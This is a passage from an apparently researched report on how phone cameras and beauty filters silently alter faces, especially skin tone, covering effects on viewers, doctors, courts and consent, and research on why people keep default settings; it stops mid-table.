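Nobody in these tests asked for lighter skin, whereas people turn on social media beauty filters to change how they look. Riccio and Oliver (2022), in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, studied eight popular Instagram filters, using versions of the FairFace pictures with the filters already applied. They sampled 5,000 faces from each of seven racial groups and ran two race classifiers on the pictures before and after filtering. The table shows the average score, out of 100, that each classifier gave to the label "White".

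| Group | DeepFace, before and after | FairFace, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4 → 7.2 | 2.6 → 6.0 |
| East Asian | 10.8 → 14.0 | 30.9 → 32.1 |
| Indian | 10.1 → 15.1 | 42.0 → 45.0 |
| Latino | 20.7 → 26.9 | 27.9 → 29.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 27.7 → 35.4 | 28.6 → 32.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 8.9 → 12.5 | 27.0 → 27.7 |
| White | 53.5 → 57.9 | 76.4 → 81.4 |

The score rose for every group, including White people, with both classifiers. The filters seem to push everyone in the same direction, but the table doesn't show clearly whom they change most. In points, the score rose most for Middle Eastern faces with DeepFace and for White faces with FairFace. In relative terms, it rose most for Black faces with both classifiers, and more than doubled with FairFace.

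A classifier's score is also a poor measure of appearance. It reflects how closely a picture resembles others with the same label. The FairFace classifier correctly identified only 15.7% of the Southeast Asian faces even before filtering. Blurring a face can also raise its White score, though for most groups by less than a beauty filter does. Riccio and Oliver call their results preliminary and think the small size of the pictures, about 300 pixels, limited the filters' effect.

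According to *OpenFilter* (2022), which describes how the filtered pictures were made, individual users, not Instagram, created all eight filters, three of which had "baby" in their names. These users had between 13,500 and 10.2 million followers. The filters' standard of beauty therefore came from popular creators and from the many people who chose their work.

TikTok made the 2023 generative filter Bold Glamour. In *What TikTok Claims, what Bold Glamour Does* (2025), Doh, Canali and Oliver analysed how it treats different groups and found that it reinforces Eurocentric beauty standards, despite TikTok's claims about inclusivity. In a companion paper, *Filters of Identity* (2025), they list lighter skin, fuller lips, smaller noses and larger eyes among the filter's effects.

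They also found that Bold Glamour classifies each face as male or female, applies different changes to each and gives users no way to correct the classification. It misclassified people in some racial groups more often, especially Black women. A Black woman is therefore more likely to get the changes meant for men. Comparing how strongly the filter alters each group would miss this inequality, because the filter makes the wrong changes rather than larger ones.

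A second analysis measured ten women's faces with and without the filter. Petrova (2025) reports in *Researchers have decoded TikTok’s viral Bold Glamour filter* that the filter made the upper lip 25% taller on average and the lower lip 16% taller. It also narrowed the nose, smoothed wrinkles and seemed to remove patches of darker pigment. Many changes to the shape of the face were under 10%, which helps explain why the result looks natural. Ten women are too few to show differences between groups.

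According to Doh's *Faces in the Machine*, people who open the Bold Glamour filter see the message "Bring a different version of yourself to life". But the filter's changes come together, so someone who chooses it for the lips also gets lighter skin. The filter's popularity therefore doesn't show that users want every change, let alone that they would want them all as a phone's default.

### Standard phone cameras

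The largest public test of phone portraits across skin tones is DXOMARK's 2023 *Smartphone portrait photography and skin-tone rendering study*. The laboratory photographed 405 scenes with three unnamed flagship phones, and had a professional photographer shoot the same scenes with a dedicated camera and edit the photos. The pictures showed 83 consumers with a wide range of skin tones, who then judged the results along with 30 professional photographers and 10 of the laboratory's experts.

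Participants picked out pictures they would not want to post on social media. DXOMARK turned the answers into a satisfaction index, on which 100 means nobody rejected a picture and 0 means more than half did. The phones' portraits averaged 61, while the photographer's scored in the mid-70s.

Satisfaction fell steadily as the skin of the person photographed got darker, among every group of judges, including the consumers who had posed. DXOMARK blames poor exposure and incorrect white balance, among other things. All three phones did about equally well with light skin, but problems appeared with any skin that wasn't fair, so the choice of phone mattered more for customers with darker skin. The gap is not inevitable, since in one example a phone satisfied the judges equally with a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person in the same scene.

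These scores measure dissatisfaction, not how much the phone changed someone's appearance. A phone that leaves a dark face underexposed, as in the wall example, may score badly because it brightened the face too little. DXOMARK also says that people did not always prefer the most accurate rendering. A phone could in principle raise its score by making everyone paler, if the judges liked that.

Later tests suggest that phones now make some faces too dark and others too bright. DXOMARK's *Understanding portrait preferences* describes a study in Riyadh in which 75 people judged portraits from four phones, including the iPhone 17 Pro and Google's Pixel 9a. Most of the phones still had trouble with darker skin indoors and in low light, and the judges sometimes found faces from the iPhone too dark. They preferred the Pixel overall, partly for its natural skin tones across a wide range of people.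 Android Headlines' *vivo x300 pro cameras fly high in dxomarks overall camera ratings* reports that DXOMARK found the Vivo X300 Pro made a dark-skinned model's skin slightly too bright.

Local taste gives companies another reason to brighten faces. In both 2024 and 2025, DXOMARK's judges in Shanghai rejected portraits because they were too dark or the face wasn't bright enough. A company that responds by making every face equally bright will change dark faces most, as in the wall example.

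The Riyadh results don't include scores by skin tone, so they can't show whether the gap from 2023 has narrowed. DXOMARK says its newer camera tests cover diverse skin tones, but a single rating for a phone can hide large differences in how well it photographs different people.

In *True to Tone?*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) tested software for making avatars. They made virtual humans from photographs of 827 people and compared the skin in 19,848 rendered pictures with the original photographs. Using both colour difference and the typology angle, they found consistently larger errors for darker skin. The same methods could test standard phone cameras more directly, but no comparable academic test of them from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist.

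Practical obstacles probably explain part of this. Researchers can download an open-weight editor, give it thousands of stored portraits and compare the files. To test a phone camera, they have to photograph people in person, and the phone provides no unprocessed portrait to compare with the finished one. A good test would measure each person's skin with a colour instrument and then photograph everyone in the same light with several phones. It would have to measure texture separately, because none of the skin-colour measures can detect a missing freckle.

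The clearest public evidence of unequal lightening comes from three image editors that most phone owners have probably never used. Phone makers presumably run similar tests and could publish the results by skin tone. The most widely used systems will remain the least audited until they or someone else publishes such results.

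## What does unnoticed enhancement do to people?

A change that nobody asked for can affect the person in the picture, people who compare themselves with that person, and doctors, jurors and others who rely on the picture as a record. Researchers have studied all three groups, but mostly using filters people chose or pictures an experimenter edited. Apparently nobody has turned skin smoothing on for half the owners of a phone model and off for the rest, without telling them, and then asked how they felt about their faces.

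### The person in the picture

The simplest effect is a better picture. Merging several frames can turn a murky restaurant portrait into one worth keeping. In a column critical of phone cameras, the news site VietNamNet acknowledges that processing makes photos brighter, sharper and less noisy, though it adds that many users now find the results artificial. DXOMARK's judges often rejected portraits for being too dark, so brightening is something many people want.

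A beauty filter can also improve how strangers judge someone. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) applied a popular filter to photographs of 462 people and had 2,748 online participants rate ten pictures each on 7-point scales. Participants never saw the same person both with and without the filter, and were not told that half the pictures were filtered. The study is one of the few large experiments on changes that viewers did not know about.

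The filter raised the typical attractiveness rating by one point. Ratings rose for 96% of the faces and fell for none. People also seemed more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy with the filter on. Psychologists call this the attractiveness halo effect, the tendency to assume that good-looking people have other good qualities.

| Trait | Average rating, before and after | Extra points per point of attractiveness | Variation that attractiveness explains |
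|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.25 → 4.71 | 0.30 → 0.12 | 33% → 4% |
| Trustworthiness | 4.05 → 4.35 | 0.20 → 0.17 | 18% → 7% |
| Sociability | 3.95 → 4.68 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 36% → 32% |
| Happiness | 3.47 → 4.22 | 0.39 → 0.35 | 26% → 19% |

The average ratings can be calculated from the published regression lines. For example, the line for intelligence before filtering is 3.18 + 0.30 × attractiveness, and the average attractiveness was 3.57, so the average intelligence rating was about 4.25.

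The other columns suggest that filters may shrink the advantage of attractive people. The filter helped the least attractive faces most, so the variance in attractiveness fell from 0.83 to 0.60. Before filtering, a face one standard deviation more attractive than average was rated about 0.27 points more intelligent (0.30 × √0.83). After filtering, that advantage was only about 0.09 points (0.12 × √0.60). The advantage in sociability fell less, from about 0.36 to 0.29.

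*Lookism* (Gulati, Lepri and Oliver, 2024), a shorter paper on the same data, calls this a possible "democratization of beauty". But the filter only has a levelling effect if everyone has it. If one brand of phone beautifies faces by default, its owners gain almost half a point of apparent intelligence over everyone else, which replaces one undeserved advantage with another.

The filter also strengthened a gender stereotype. Raters found women more attractive than men and men more intelligent than women, and both gaps grew after filtering. A woman whose phone beautifies her may therefore seem more intelligent than before, but by a smaller margin than a man with the same phone.

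It is harder to establish how the photographed person feels, because most of the evidence comes from surveys of people who filter their own selfies. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a systematic review from October 2026, describes two surveys by Garg and colleagues covering 780 users of AI beauty filters. The strongest predictor of filter use was how well the filtered picture matched the person's ideal self. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure used filters about half a standard deviation more. This may explain why people turn filters on, but it is weak evidence of how they feel when their phone enhances a photo automatically.

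Surveys also struggle to show whether editing or low self-esteem came first. *How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem* tested whether editing makes people treat themselves as objects to look at and compare themselves with others, then feel less attractive, and then lose self-esteem. Its 403 participants were mostly students, and nobody assigned them to edit or not, so people with low self-esteem may simply edit more. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* measured people more than once, which gives better evidence of order. Its results suggest that anxiety about appearance and efforts to manage appearance, which include filter use, each predict the other over time. Both effects could occur in the same person, who might use a filter out of anxiety and then like their unfiltered face less.

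It's unclear how much of this carries over to a silent default. Someone who chooses to smooth a selfie knows that the smooth face isn't quite theirs. Someone who doesn't know about the smoothing might believe the picture and feel better about their looks. They might also feel worse when they look in a mirror. Mel Wells was annoyed that her Samsung removed her freckles, but she noticed the change. There seem to be no experiments on people who didn't notice.

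### People who compare themselves with the picture

The evidence on viewers includes experiments. Fioravanti, Bocci Benucci and colleagues (2022) reviewed only experiments in *How the Exposure to Beauty Ideals on Social Networking Sites*, reasoning that correlations alone cannot support firm conclusions about how social media affects body image.

*Picture Perfect* (Kleemans et al., 2018) probably reports the experiment closest to unnoticed enhancement. The researchers randomly assigned 144 girls aged 14 to 18 to see either original Instagram selfies or versions that the researchers had retouched and reshaped. Girls who saw the edited versions rated the photos more positively but reported a lower body image afterwards, especially if they tended to compare themselves with others. They noticed the filters and effects but mostly missed the reshaping, and girls in both groups called the pictures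 realistic.

So people can like a picture, believe it and feel worse after seeing it. A company that tested only which version viewers preferred would have concluded that the edited selfies were better. But Kleemans and colleagues edited body shape as well as skin, and a typical phone default changes much less.

### Generated faces and real job candidates

Alvero and colleagues tested whether idealized faces also change how people judge others. They first measured how idealized generated faces are by comparing 51,300 of them with about 89,000 photographs of real people. The generated faces came from 27 image generators, released between 2022 and 2026, using prompts that named a group, a sex and an occupation but never mentioned looks. Three automated scoring models scored the generated faces higher, by averages of 1.23, 0.94 and 0.43 standard deviations. On the two main scoring models, 37%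 of the faces from prompts for women outscored the median professional fashion model.

Scoring models can be biased, so 550 American adults also rated 1,374 of the pictures from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10. Each of the 23 generators with at least ten rated pictures had a higher average, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. The scoring models had rated faces from three of these generators, all recent commercial systems, no higher than the photographs, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that it had solved the problem.

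The generators idealized some groups more than others. Faces generated from prompts for White people scored highest on average, and those from prompts for Nigerian people scored lowest. On one measure, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.61 standard deviations among generated faces and 0.23 among photographs, so a constant bias in the scoring model can't explain all of it. No one had asked for these differences, just as no one had asked the image editor models to lighten skin.

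In the hiring experiment, 570 American adults judged applicants for a job as a Customer Success Associate. Everyone first rated the same four candidates, which showed how strict each person was. Then they saw eight more profiles with one of three kinds of face: unedited photographs, retouched versions of the same photographs, or AI-generated faces picked for high attractiveness ratings. These profiles were mixed with twelve real candidates who were the same for everyone, and the main outcome was how participants rated those twelve.

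| Other faces the participants saw | Real candidates advanced to interview | Hireability, compared with the unedited group | Trustworthiness, compared with the unedited group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.4% | – | – |
| Retouched | 78.2% | no difference | 0.01 higher |
| AI-generated | 72.5% | 0.15 lower | 0.17 lower |

The real candidates lost about one interview in twenty when raters saw the generated faces. The effects on their ratings were small on a 7-point scale, but the candidates did nothing to cause them and couldn't have known about them. Profiles with AI-generated faces got slightly higher hireability and trustworthiness ratings than the same profiles with unedited faces. Retouching neither helped the people who were retouched nor hurt anyone else.

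The experiment by Alvero and colleagues is fairly good news about ordinary enhancement. Their retouching, modelled on the one-tap button in the popular editing app Facetune, smoothed and brightened skin without changing the shape of the face, much as a mild beauty default would. If such retouching strongly distorted people's judgments of others, the experiment would probably have shown it.

But the retouching was very mild. It raised one scoring model's rating by only 0.127 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and no human rated the retouched faces. The generated faces averaged 5.75 with human raters and the unedited ones 2.99, a gap of 2.76 points. The filter that Gulati and colleagues used raised average attractiveness by 1.44 points, about half as much. If the effect on hireability grew in proportion to attractiveness, such a filter would lower other candidates' ratings by

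0.146 × 1.44 / 2.76 ≈ 0.076 points

The published significance level implies a standard error of about 0.07 in this experiment, so an effect of that size would have been indistinguishable from noise. Detecting it reliably would take roughly seven times as many participants. The result therefore rules out a large effect of mild smoothing, but not a small effect of heavier filters. Even a tiny effect on each judgment could matter when a filter is the default on hundreds of millions of phones.

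The proportional rule is also only a guess. In a separate task, people recognized the eight generated faces as AI-generated 79% of the time, so participants may have reacted to the faces' artificial polish rather than their beauty. The experiment also covered only one job and one session.

### Skin photographs sent to doctors

A photo that has been made to look pleasing may mislead a doctor. In Britain, patients who ask for an appointment are often sent a link to upload a photo, which the doctor uses to decide how soon to see them. Payne, Woywodt and colleagues warn in *How a lack of visual fidelity in patient-generated images risks compromising care* (2026) that phones were not built for this. In their own summary, Bangor University's *Smartphone photos may be misleading doctors and putting patients at risk* (2026), they say that processing and compression can flatten a rash, soften swelling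 or shift the colour of a lesion. In remote consultations, doctors have also missed jaundice and the blue tinge caused by low oxygen.

Zeng's skin correction, which makes skin colours more alike, could hide a symptom even though nobody designed it as a beauty filter. If early jaundice shifts a patient's skin by 3 units from its usual colour, a correction at a strength of 0.3 reduces the shift to 2.1, just below what viewers can notice.

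Measurements of real phones broadly agree. *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology* (Kang and Kim, 2025) compared pictures of 965 Korean people taken with a phone, a tablet and a DSLR, a type of camera professionals use. Redness averaged 17.9 in the DSLR pictures and between 10.1 and 10.5 on the phone and tablet, a loss of over 40%. The phone's colours differed from the DSLR's by 10.6 units on average, and never by less than 3.45. The phone's pictures were darker, but they also contained much less yellow, so the average face would move from tan to intermediate, a lighter category, when classified by typology angle.

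The DSLR pictures came from a measurement room with its own lamps, while the phone and tablet pictures came from a waiting room with ordinary ceiling lights. Kang and Kim's figures therefore combine the effects of processing and lighting. The total error is still relevant to doctors because patients also photograph themselves under ceiling lights, but an engineer couldn't use it to tell which step to fix.

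Much of the error was consistent enough to correct. A single colour correction, fitted to matching pairs of pictures, reduced the phone's average error to 4.1 units. Separate corrections for the forehead, chin and other areas brought two measures of pigmentation into excellent agreement between devices. But a family doctor with one uploaded photo has no matching pair for fitting a correction, and no colour formula can restore texture that the software has smoothed away.

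Enhancement doesn't seem to help specialists much either. In *Assessment of image quality on the diagnostic performance of clinicians*, Oloruntoba, Asghari-Jafarabadi and colleagues (2025) had 18 dermatology clinicians assess 101 skin lesions in low-quality, high-quality and HDR-enhanced versions. The clinicians did best with the high-quality versions, reaching 70% accuracy when sorting lesions into two classes. The images were magnified close-ups rather than ordinary phone photos, and the estimates are rough because so few clinicians took part.

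*Best Practices for Capturing Clinical and Dermoscopic Images With Smartphone Photography* (2025) tells clinicians to turn off filters and night mode, which may make a picture less accurate. *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection* calls accurate colour and high resolution critical for identifying skin diseases.

Still, most phone pictures seem good enough. Ali and Thomsen (2026), in *Photography in dermatology*, conclude that automatic white balance is generally adequate for routine clinical photographs if the lighting is standardized. In *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis* (2026), 61 of 71 patients' eczema photos were useful. ConsultantLive's *Benefits of Smartphone Photo Use in Dermatology Depend on Image Quality* describes a study in which doctors found pictures of 92 patients acceptable in 95% of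 cases. The doctors wanted better clarity in 54%, better lighting in 39% and better colour accuracy in only 12%. Phones' automatic processing often helps with noise and poor light, so turning it all off could spoil more medical photographs than it saved.

However, these approval rates may include photographs that have lost medically important details. A doctor who sees only the picture can tell that it is blurred, but not that software has removed a faint rash from it. The result looks like a good photograph of healthy skin, so it probably counts as acceptable.

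Nobody seems to have counted the diagnoses that doctors missed because of phone processing. Bangor University describes safety incidents in remote consultations as relatively rare. ICT&Health's *When smartphone images misrepresent clinical truth* (2026) notes that health services often don't store video consultations, which makes it hard to check them afterwards. Even when a picture clearly misled someone, the cause can be uncertain. In *Overcalling a teledermatology selfie*, three doctors suspected from a patient's selfie that blood had collected under a wound and needed urgent attention. It turned out to be a dark, smooth crust over skin that was healing well. The phone's processing may have played no part in the mistake.

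Patients with darker skin probably face the greatest risk, since signs that show as colour changes are already harder to see on their skin and the processing may be less accurate. Bangor University suggests a healthcare mode that turns filters off and warns when a picture is too poor for a clinical decision. This would help patients who know they are taking a medical photograph, but not someone who later shows a doctor an old holiday picture to check whether a mole has changed.

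### Phone pictures in court

Court disputes about enhancement have arisen mainly when a lawyer wanted to enlarge an image. At the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, who had shot three people at a protest in Wisconsin, prosecutors wanted to use an iPad to zoom in on drone footage. The defence objected that Apple's software would be "creating what it thinks is there, not what necessarily is there" (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Arbitration Tech Toolbox*, 2025). The judge wanted an expert to show that zooming did not distort the picture. The prosecutors had no expert ready, and the jury watched the original footage.

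Engadget's *Rittenhouse defense incorrectly claims iPad pinch-to-zoom modifies footage* treats the defense's objection to zooming as a technical mistake. The objection was at least exaggerated. Ordinary enlargement has to add pixels, but it usually does so by blending neighbouring ones. Between pixels with brightness 100 and 140, for example, it might add one at 120. This can blur an outline, but it can't add a gun the way a generative model might.

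A similar dispute followed over a still picture that the state crime laboratory had enlarged. Prosecutors wanted to use it to show that Rittenhouse had pointed his gun at people. The laboratory's analyst said the program added pixels and he could not be certain of their colour, according to CTV News' *Blow up at Rittenhouse trial over enlarging photos and video*. The judge admitted the picture anyway. Bauer reports for the Associated Press that the judge left the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

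A Washington court was stricter in 2024 and excluded a phone video that the defence in a criminal case had run through AI software from Topaz Labs. The software sharpened the video and added 16 times as many pixels as the original contained. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the state challenged the video under a rule that novel scientific methods need general acceptance among experts.

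In each of these disputes, somebody enhanced the picture on purpose, and the court could use an earlier version instead. When a phone enhances a picture automatically, the enhanced file is usually the only one, so people in the courtroom have nothing to compare it with and may not think to object. Law Week Colorado's *AI adds complexity to challenges with video evidence* says that courts' rules for authenticating video, which mostly grew out of the arrival of photography, offer little guidance on evaluating or disclosing AI enhancement.

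Brightness may cause the most trouble. SWGDE, a working group that writes guidance on digital evidence, cautions that HDR can produce a picture with a greater visual range than the eye normally sees. Suppose a driver says a pedestrian was invisible in the dark, but a passer-by photographed the scene in night mode a minute later. The picture shows a well-lit street, and the jury may conclude that the driver is lying.

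Automatic enhancement can also distort photographs of injuries, since bruises show mainly as colour. *General data protection regulation* (2026), a proposal for forensic photography, warns that phone software favours lighter skin tones and that automatic white balance can still get colours wrong. It advises using the same device throughout when photographing coloured lesions. A victim who photographs a bruise at home is unlikely to know this, and if the phone makes the bruise look fainter, the picture may count against them. No documented case seems to have been decided by a phone's default processing, but people would rarely have noticed if one had.

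### Can it be wrong without doing harm?

Suppose a phone removes a third of the freckles from a stranger in the background of a holiday photo. No doctor or court uses the photo, nobody compares themselves with the stranger, and the stranger never sees it. Has anyone wronged the stranger?

Unnoticed enhancement may wrong people even when it doesn't harm them. Philosophers often give the example of an intruder who naps in an empty house, leaves everything as it was and never gets caught. The owner has lost nothing, but the intruder still used their property without permission. A person's likeness seems at least as personal as their property. Removing freckles also implies that the face is better without them, and a person who doesn't know about the change can't disagree. This would explain why people object even to flattering edits, as Wells did.

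The other answer is that this argument would rule out too much, because no camera shows a face exactly as it is. White balance removes the orange light of a lamp from a stranger's cheeks, and no one thinks the photographer should have asked first. If every alteration needed consent, nobody could photograph a crowd. Someone who takes this side can also explain the TikTok complaints by ordinary harms, instead of claiming that people can be wronged without being harmed. Users felt disturbed and lost trust in the app once they found out. On this view, a stranger who never finds out, and whom nobody treats differently, has not been wronged.

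Defenders of consent can fall back on the narrower claim that enhancement needs permission only when it aims to show a different face, as when it moves a jaw, lightens skin or removes a mole. Correcting the camera's errors would need no permission, since the aim is to show the face that was there. Noise reduction is harder to classify because it can remove pores by accident, but TikTok's altered jaws would clearly need permission under this rule.

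Even if most people would agree to a little smoothing, one person's agreement doesn't speak for another, and a phone can show a prompt only to its owner, who may not be in the picture. It seems right that unnoticed enhancement can wrong the person photographed without harming them, although the wrong in a typical photograph is slight. This claim matters most when a company has good evidence that a change is harmless, because those who accept it will think the company still owes the person an explanation, while those who reject it will think the evidence is enough.

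## Why do people leave the setting alone?

When Samsung defended its beauty filter in 2016, it pointed out that customers could switch it off. If most of them left it on, a company could take that as approval. Whether that is reasonable depends on why they left it on. Psychologists and economists have studied why people keep default settings for decades, though mostly on forms rather than cameras.

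### Organ donors

In the best-known study, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) compared the share of people who counted as organ donors in European countries that required donors to register and in those that presumed consent unless people objected. The share was between 4% and 28% in the four countries that required registration, and between 86% and nearly 100% in the countries that presumed consent.

Countries differ in many other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state. Some were told they would be organ donors by default, some were told they would not be, and the rest had to choose without a default. Changing the default took one mouse click. The share who agreed to donate was 42% when the default was not to donate, 82% when it was to donate, and 79% with no default.

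If nobody opposes a default just to be contrary, roughly 42% of people would donate under either default, 18% would refuse under either, and the other 40% would keep whichever default they are given. In the no-default group, where people had to decide, 79% chose to donate, which suggests that people who favour donation make up about 37 of those 40 points. With only about 54 people per group, this estimate could easily be off by ten points or more.

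Presumed consent had a much smaller effect on actual donations. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that it raised donations by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Registers counted silence as consent, but families sometimes objected and doctors hesitated to rely on the default. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many.

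### How strong are defaults?

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people who had to opt out of an option with people who had to opt into it. On average, the two groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In yes-or-no choices, about 27 more people in every 100 ended up with an option when it was the default. Results varied widely. The effect was clearly positive in 46 datasets, unclear in ten, and negative in two.

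Averages like this may be too high, because researchers and journals tend to publish successes. Debate over this became heated after Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to how choices are presented that leave every option available. They found an average effect of 0.45 (later corrected to 0.43) across all nudges, and 0.62 for defaults. They also found signs of publication bias, but based their main conclusions on the unadjusted average.

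*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the corrected data by averaging many statistical models. Some models estimate how much less likely unsuccessful results are to be published, and others use the tendency of small, imprecise studies to report bigger effects. The average effect across all nudges fell to 0.04.

They gave no separate figure for defaults. The closest figure is for "structure" nudges, which also include changes to the effort an option takes and to the range of options available. The table converts the estimates into shares of people, using the method Jachimowicz and colleagues applied to yes-or-no choices. If half of people pick an option when it isn't the default, the share who pick it after a nudge of size d is (1 + sin d)/2.

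| Estimate | d | Share who pick the option, up from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 | 81% |
| Defaults, Mertens and colleagues | 0.62 | 79% |
| All nudges, unadjusted | 0.43 | 71% |
| All nudges, adjusted by Maier and colleagues | 0.04 | 52% |
| Structure nudges, unadjusted | 0.58 | 77% |
| Structure nudges, adjusted | 0.12 | 56% |
| Structure nudges, adjusted, most precise results only | 0.23 | 61% |

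The adjusted figure of 0.12 has a plausible range of 0.00 to 0.43, and the data fit "no average effect" about as well as "some effect". The correction therefore makes the size of default effects very uncertain but doesn't show that they are zero. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues write that with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title.

In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), who also criticize the nudge literature, applied three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They still named defaults as one of the few nudges that might work consistently, but they based this on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so their view isn't independent support.

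There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. *Meaningless Means #1* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2022) suggests that many researchers don't bother to study defaults because everyone already knows they work. That fits a check by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which suggested that studies with large effects were missing and that adding them would raise the average effect to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

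The dispute continues. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections assume effects are spread symmetrically around their average. An average near zero then implies that many nudges backfired and were never published, although 91% of the published effects are positive. In the same models, the positive effects still average 0.26 to 0.44. This is a fair criticism of the headline result, but it offers limited reassurance, because any wide spread around zero has a positive half with a respectable average, and a designer can't know in advance which half a new nudge will fall into.

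Newer, larger datasets have mostly been discouraging for nudges in general. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of two American government nudge units, covering 165 trials and more than 37 million people, so selective publication could not bias their results. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their average effect is higher than those found in this kind of field research. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a review of 14 meta-analyses with over 1,600 studies, in which the average effect was indistinguishable from zero after correction. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for climate-related behaviour in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

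None of this settles whether defaults work. They probably do, with an average effect smaller than 0.68 that varies widely between contexts. But even a small effect can reach many people. On a phone with 100 million owners, a default that shifts six people in every hundred changes the pictures of six million.

### Effort, endorsement and endowment

Researchers usually give three reasons why people stick with a default. Switching takes effort. People may also read the default as a recommendation from someone who knows better, which Jachimowicz and colleagues call endorsement. And once people regard the default as what they already have, they judge the alternative by what they would lose, which is called endowment.

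To test these explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design involved each one. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment played more of a role. Effort made no detectable difference, but it hardly varied across the studies. Real institutions do vary the effort required. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then started requiring a notarized statement.

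Phones also differ in how much effort it takes to opt out. SlashGear's *5 iPhone Camera Settings You May Not Know You Can Change* explains that many of the iPhone's camera settings are in a separate app, and that most changes made inside the camera reset by the next time it opens. Owners have to opt out repeatedly unless they find the option that preserves their changes. According to PhoneArena's *Do you use manual controls for your phone's camera?*, some companies have removed the switch for HDR, so owners can't turn it off.

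Time pressure probably matters as well. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments in which defaults helped most when people had to decide quickly, and helped little or not at all when they had longer. Someone photographing a child about to blow out candles has perhaps two seconds, which is too little time to change a setting in a menu.

People may leave a camera's default setting alone partly because they take it as the manufacturer's recommendation. Most owners reasonably assume that Apple's or Google's engineers know more about noise reduction than they do. It's less obvious that owners should also trust those engineers to decide how many freckles a person should have in a photo. Owners also can't take a default as advice unless they know that somebody chose it.

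The endowment effect could be stronger for a phone camera's default than for a ticked box on a form, because the camera's default may have shaped every picture someone has taken of themselves for two years. A person who is used to the smoothed version might think the unsmoothed one looks worse, or that they have aged. This is a guess, and there seems to be no experiment on it.

All three explanations assume that people face a choice and then avoid the effort of making it, defer, or keep what they have. In the organ donation experiment, participants could read about the default and its alternative on the same screen. By contrast, a camera shows its owner one finished picture. A version with less smoothing usually doesn't exist as a file or a preview, so the owner can't compare the two and never decides against the alternative. Even an owner who finds a slider labelled "Beauty level 2" can't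 tell from the label what level 0 would look like. With silent enhancement, people may leave the setting alone mainly because they don't know there is anything to decide.

### How many people change their camera settings?

The available public data is poor. Android Authority's *We asked, you told us* (2019) reports a reader poll, with about 30,000 votes, on how often people use manual camera mode. The most common answer was "sometimes", while 29.5% said "rarely" and 24% had never used it. The main reason readers gave for not using it more was the time it takes. In PhoneArena's *Poll results*, about 40% of 1,266 respondents mostly used automatic mode, and 22% very often used manual modes, effects or extra settings.

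People who vote in polls on phone websites are enthusiasts, so the share of ordinary owners who change anything is probably much lower. Some who answered "never" had no manual mode. The polls are also a poor measure of who changes enhancement settings, since somebody can set the shutter speed by hand every day without ever touching skin smoothing. Phone makers could presumably count how many owners turn off each kind of enhancement, but none seems to have published the figures.

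### Three ways a default can be biased

What an owner could have done about a default also depends on where the problem comes from. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the standard classification of bias in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, so a camera that made every picture slightly too blue wouldn't count.

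Preexisting bias comes from attitudes that people held before anyone designed the system. Huawei's one-way "Whiten" slider is an example, since it followed a beauty standard much older than phones.

Technical bias comes from the limits of hardware or algorithms. For example, a phone's noise filter tends to remove more detail from darker faces, even if nobody wants them smoother.

Emergent bias appears only in use, when people or circumstances differ from what the designers planned for. A colour correction tuned for holiday snapshots develops this bias if patients start sending doctors pictures of rashes and the correction hides more symptoms on dark skin than on light skin.

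An owner who dislikes the whitening slider can set it to zero once they find it. The noise filter usually has no switch, and the patient has no reason to look for one because the picture seems fine. Someone who leaves the camera alone could be expressing an opinion about the slider, but hardly about the other two.

### Does doing nothing show consent?

Defenders of a default can argue that people act when they care. Owners who hate a feature search for the switch, complain online or buy another phone. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, cites a finding that nudges work only when they steer people toward options they already want. If that holds generally, a default that nearly everyone keeps is at least acceptable to nearly all of them. The organ donation experiment offers some support, because most people who accepted the donor default would apparently have chosen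 to be donors anyway.

But the same experiment also shows that inaction is not reliable evidence of consent. When the default was not to donate, 58% stayed non-donors, though only 21% refused when they had to choose. An official who read inaction as consent would have concluded that most people were content not to donate, and would have concluded the opposite if the default had been to donate.

With cameras the inference is weaker still, because people also have to know that the setting exists. Suppose that a share a of owners know about it, a share p dislike its effect, and a share s of those who know and dislike it get round to switching it off. The share who switch it off is then

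f = a × p × s

If a company observes that 5% of owners turn smoothing off, very different levels of dislike could explain it. The values here are invented:

| Owners who know about the setting | Those who know and dislike it who act | Owners who dislike the effect |
|---|---|---|
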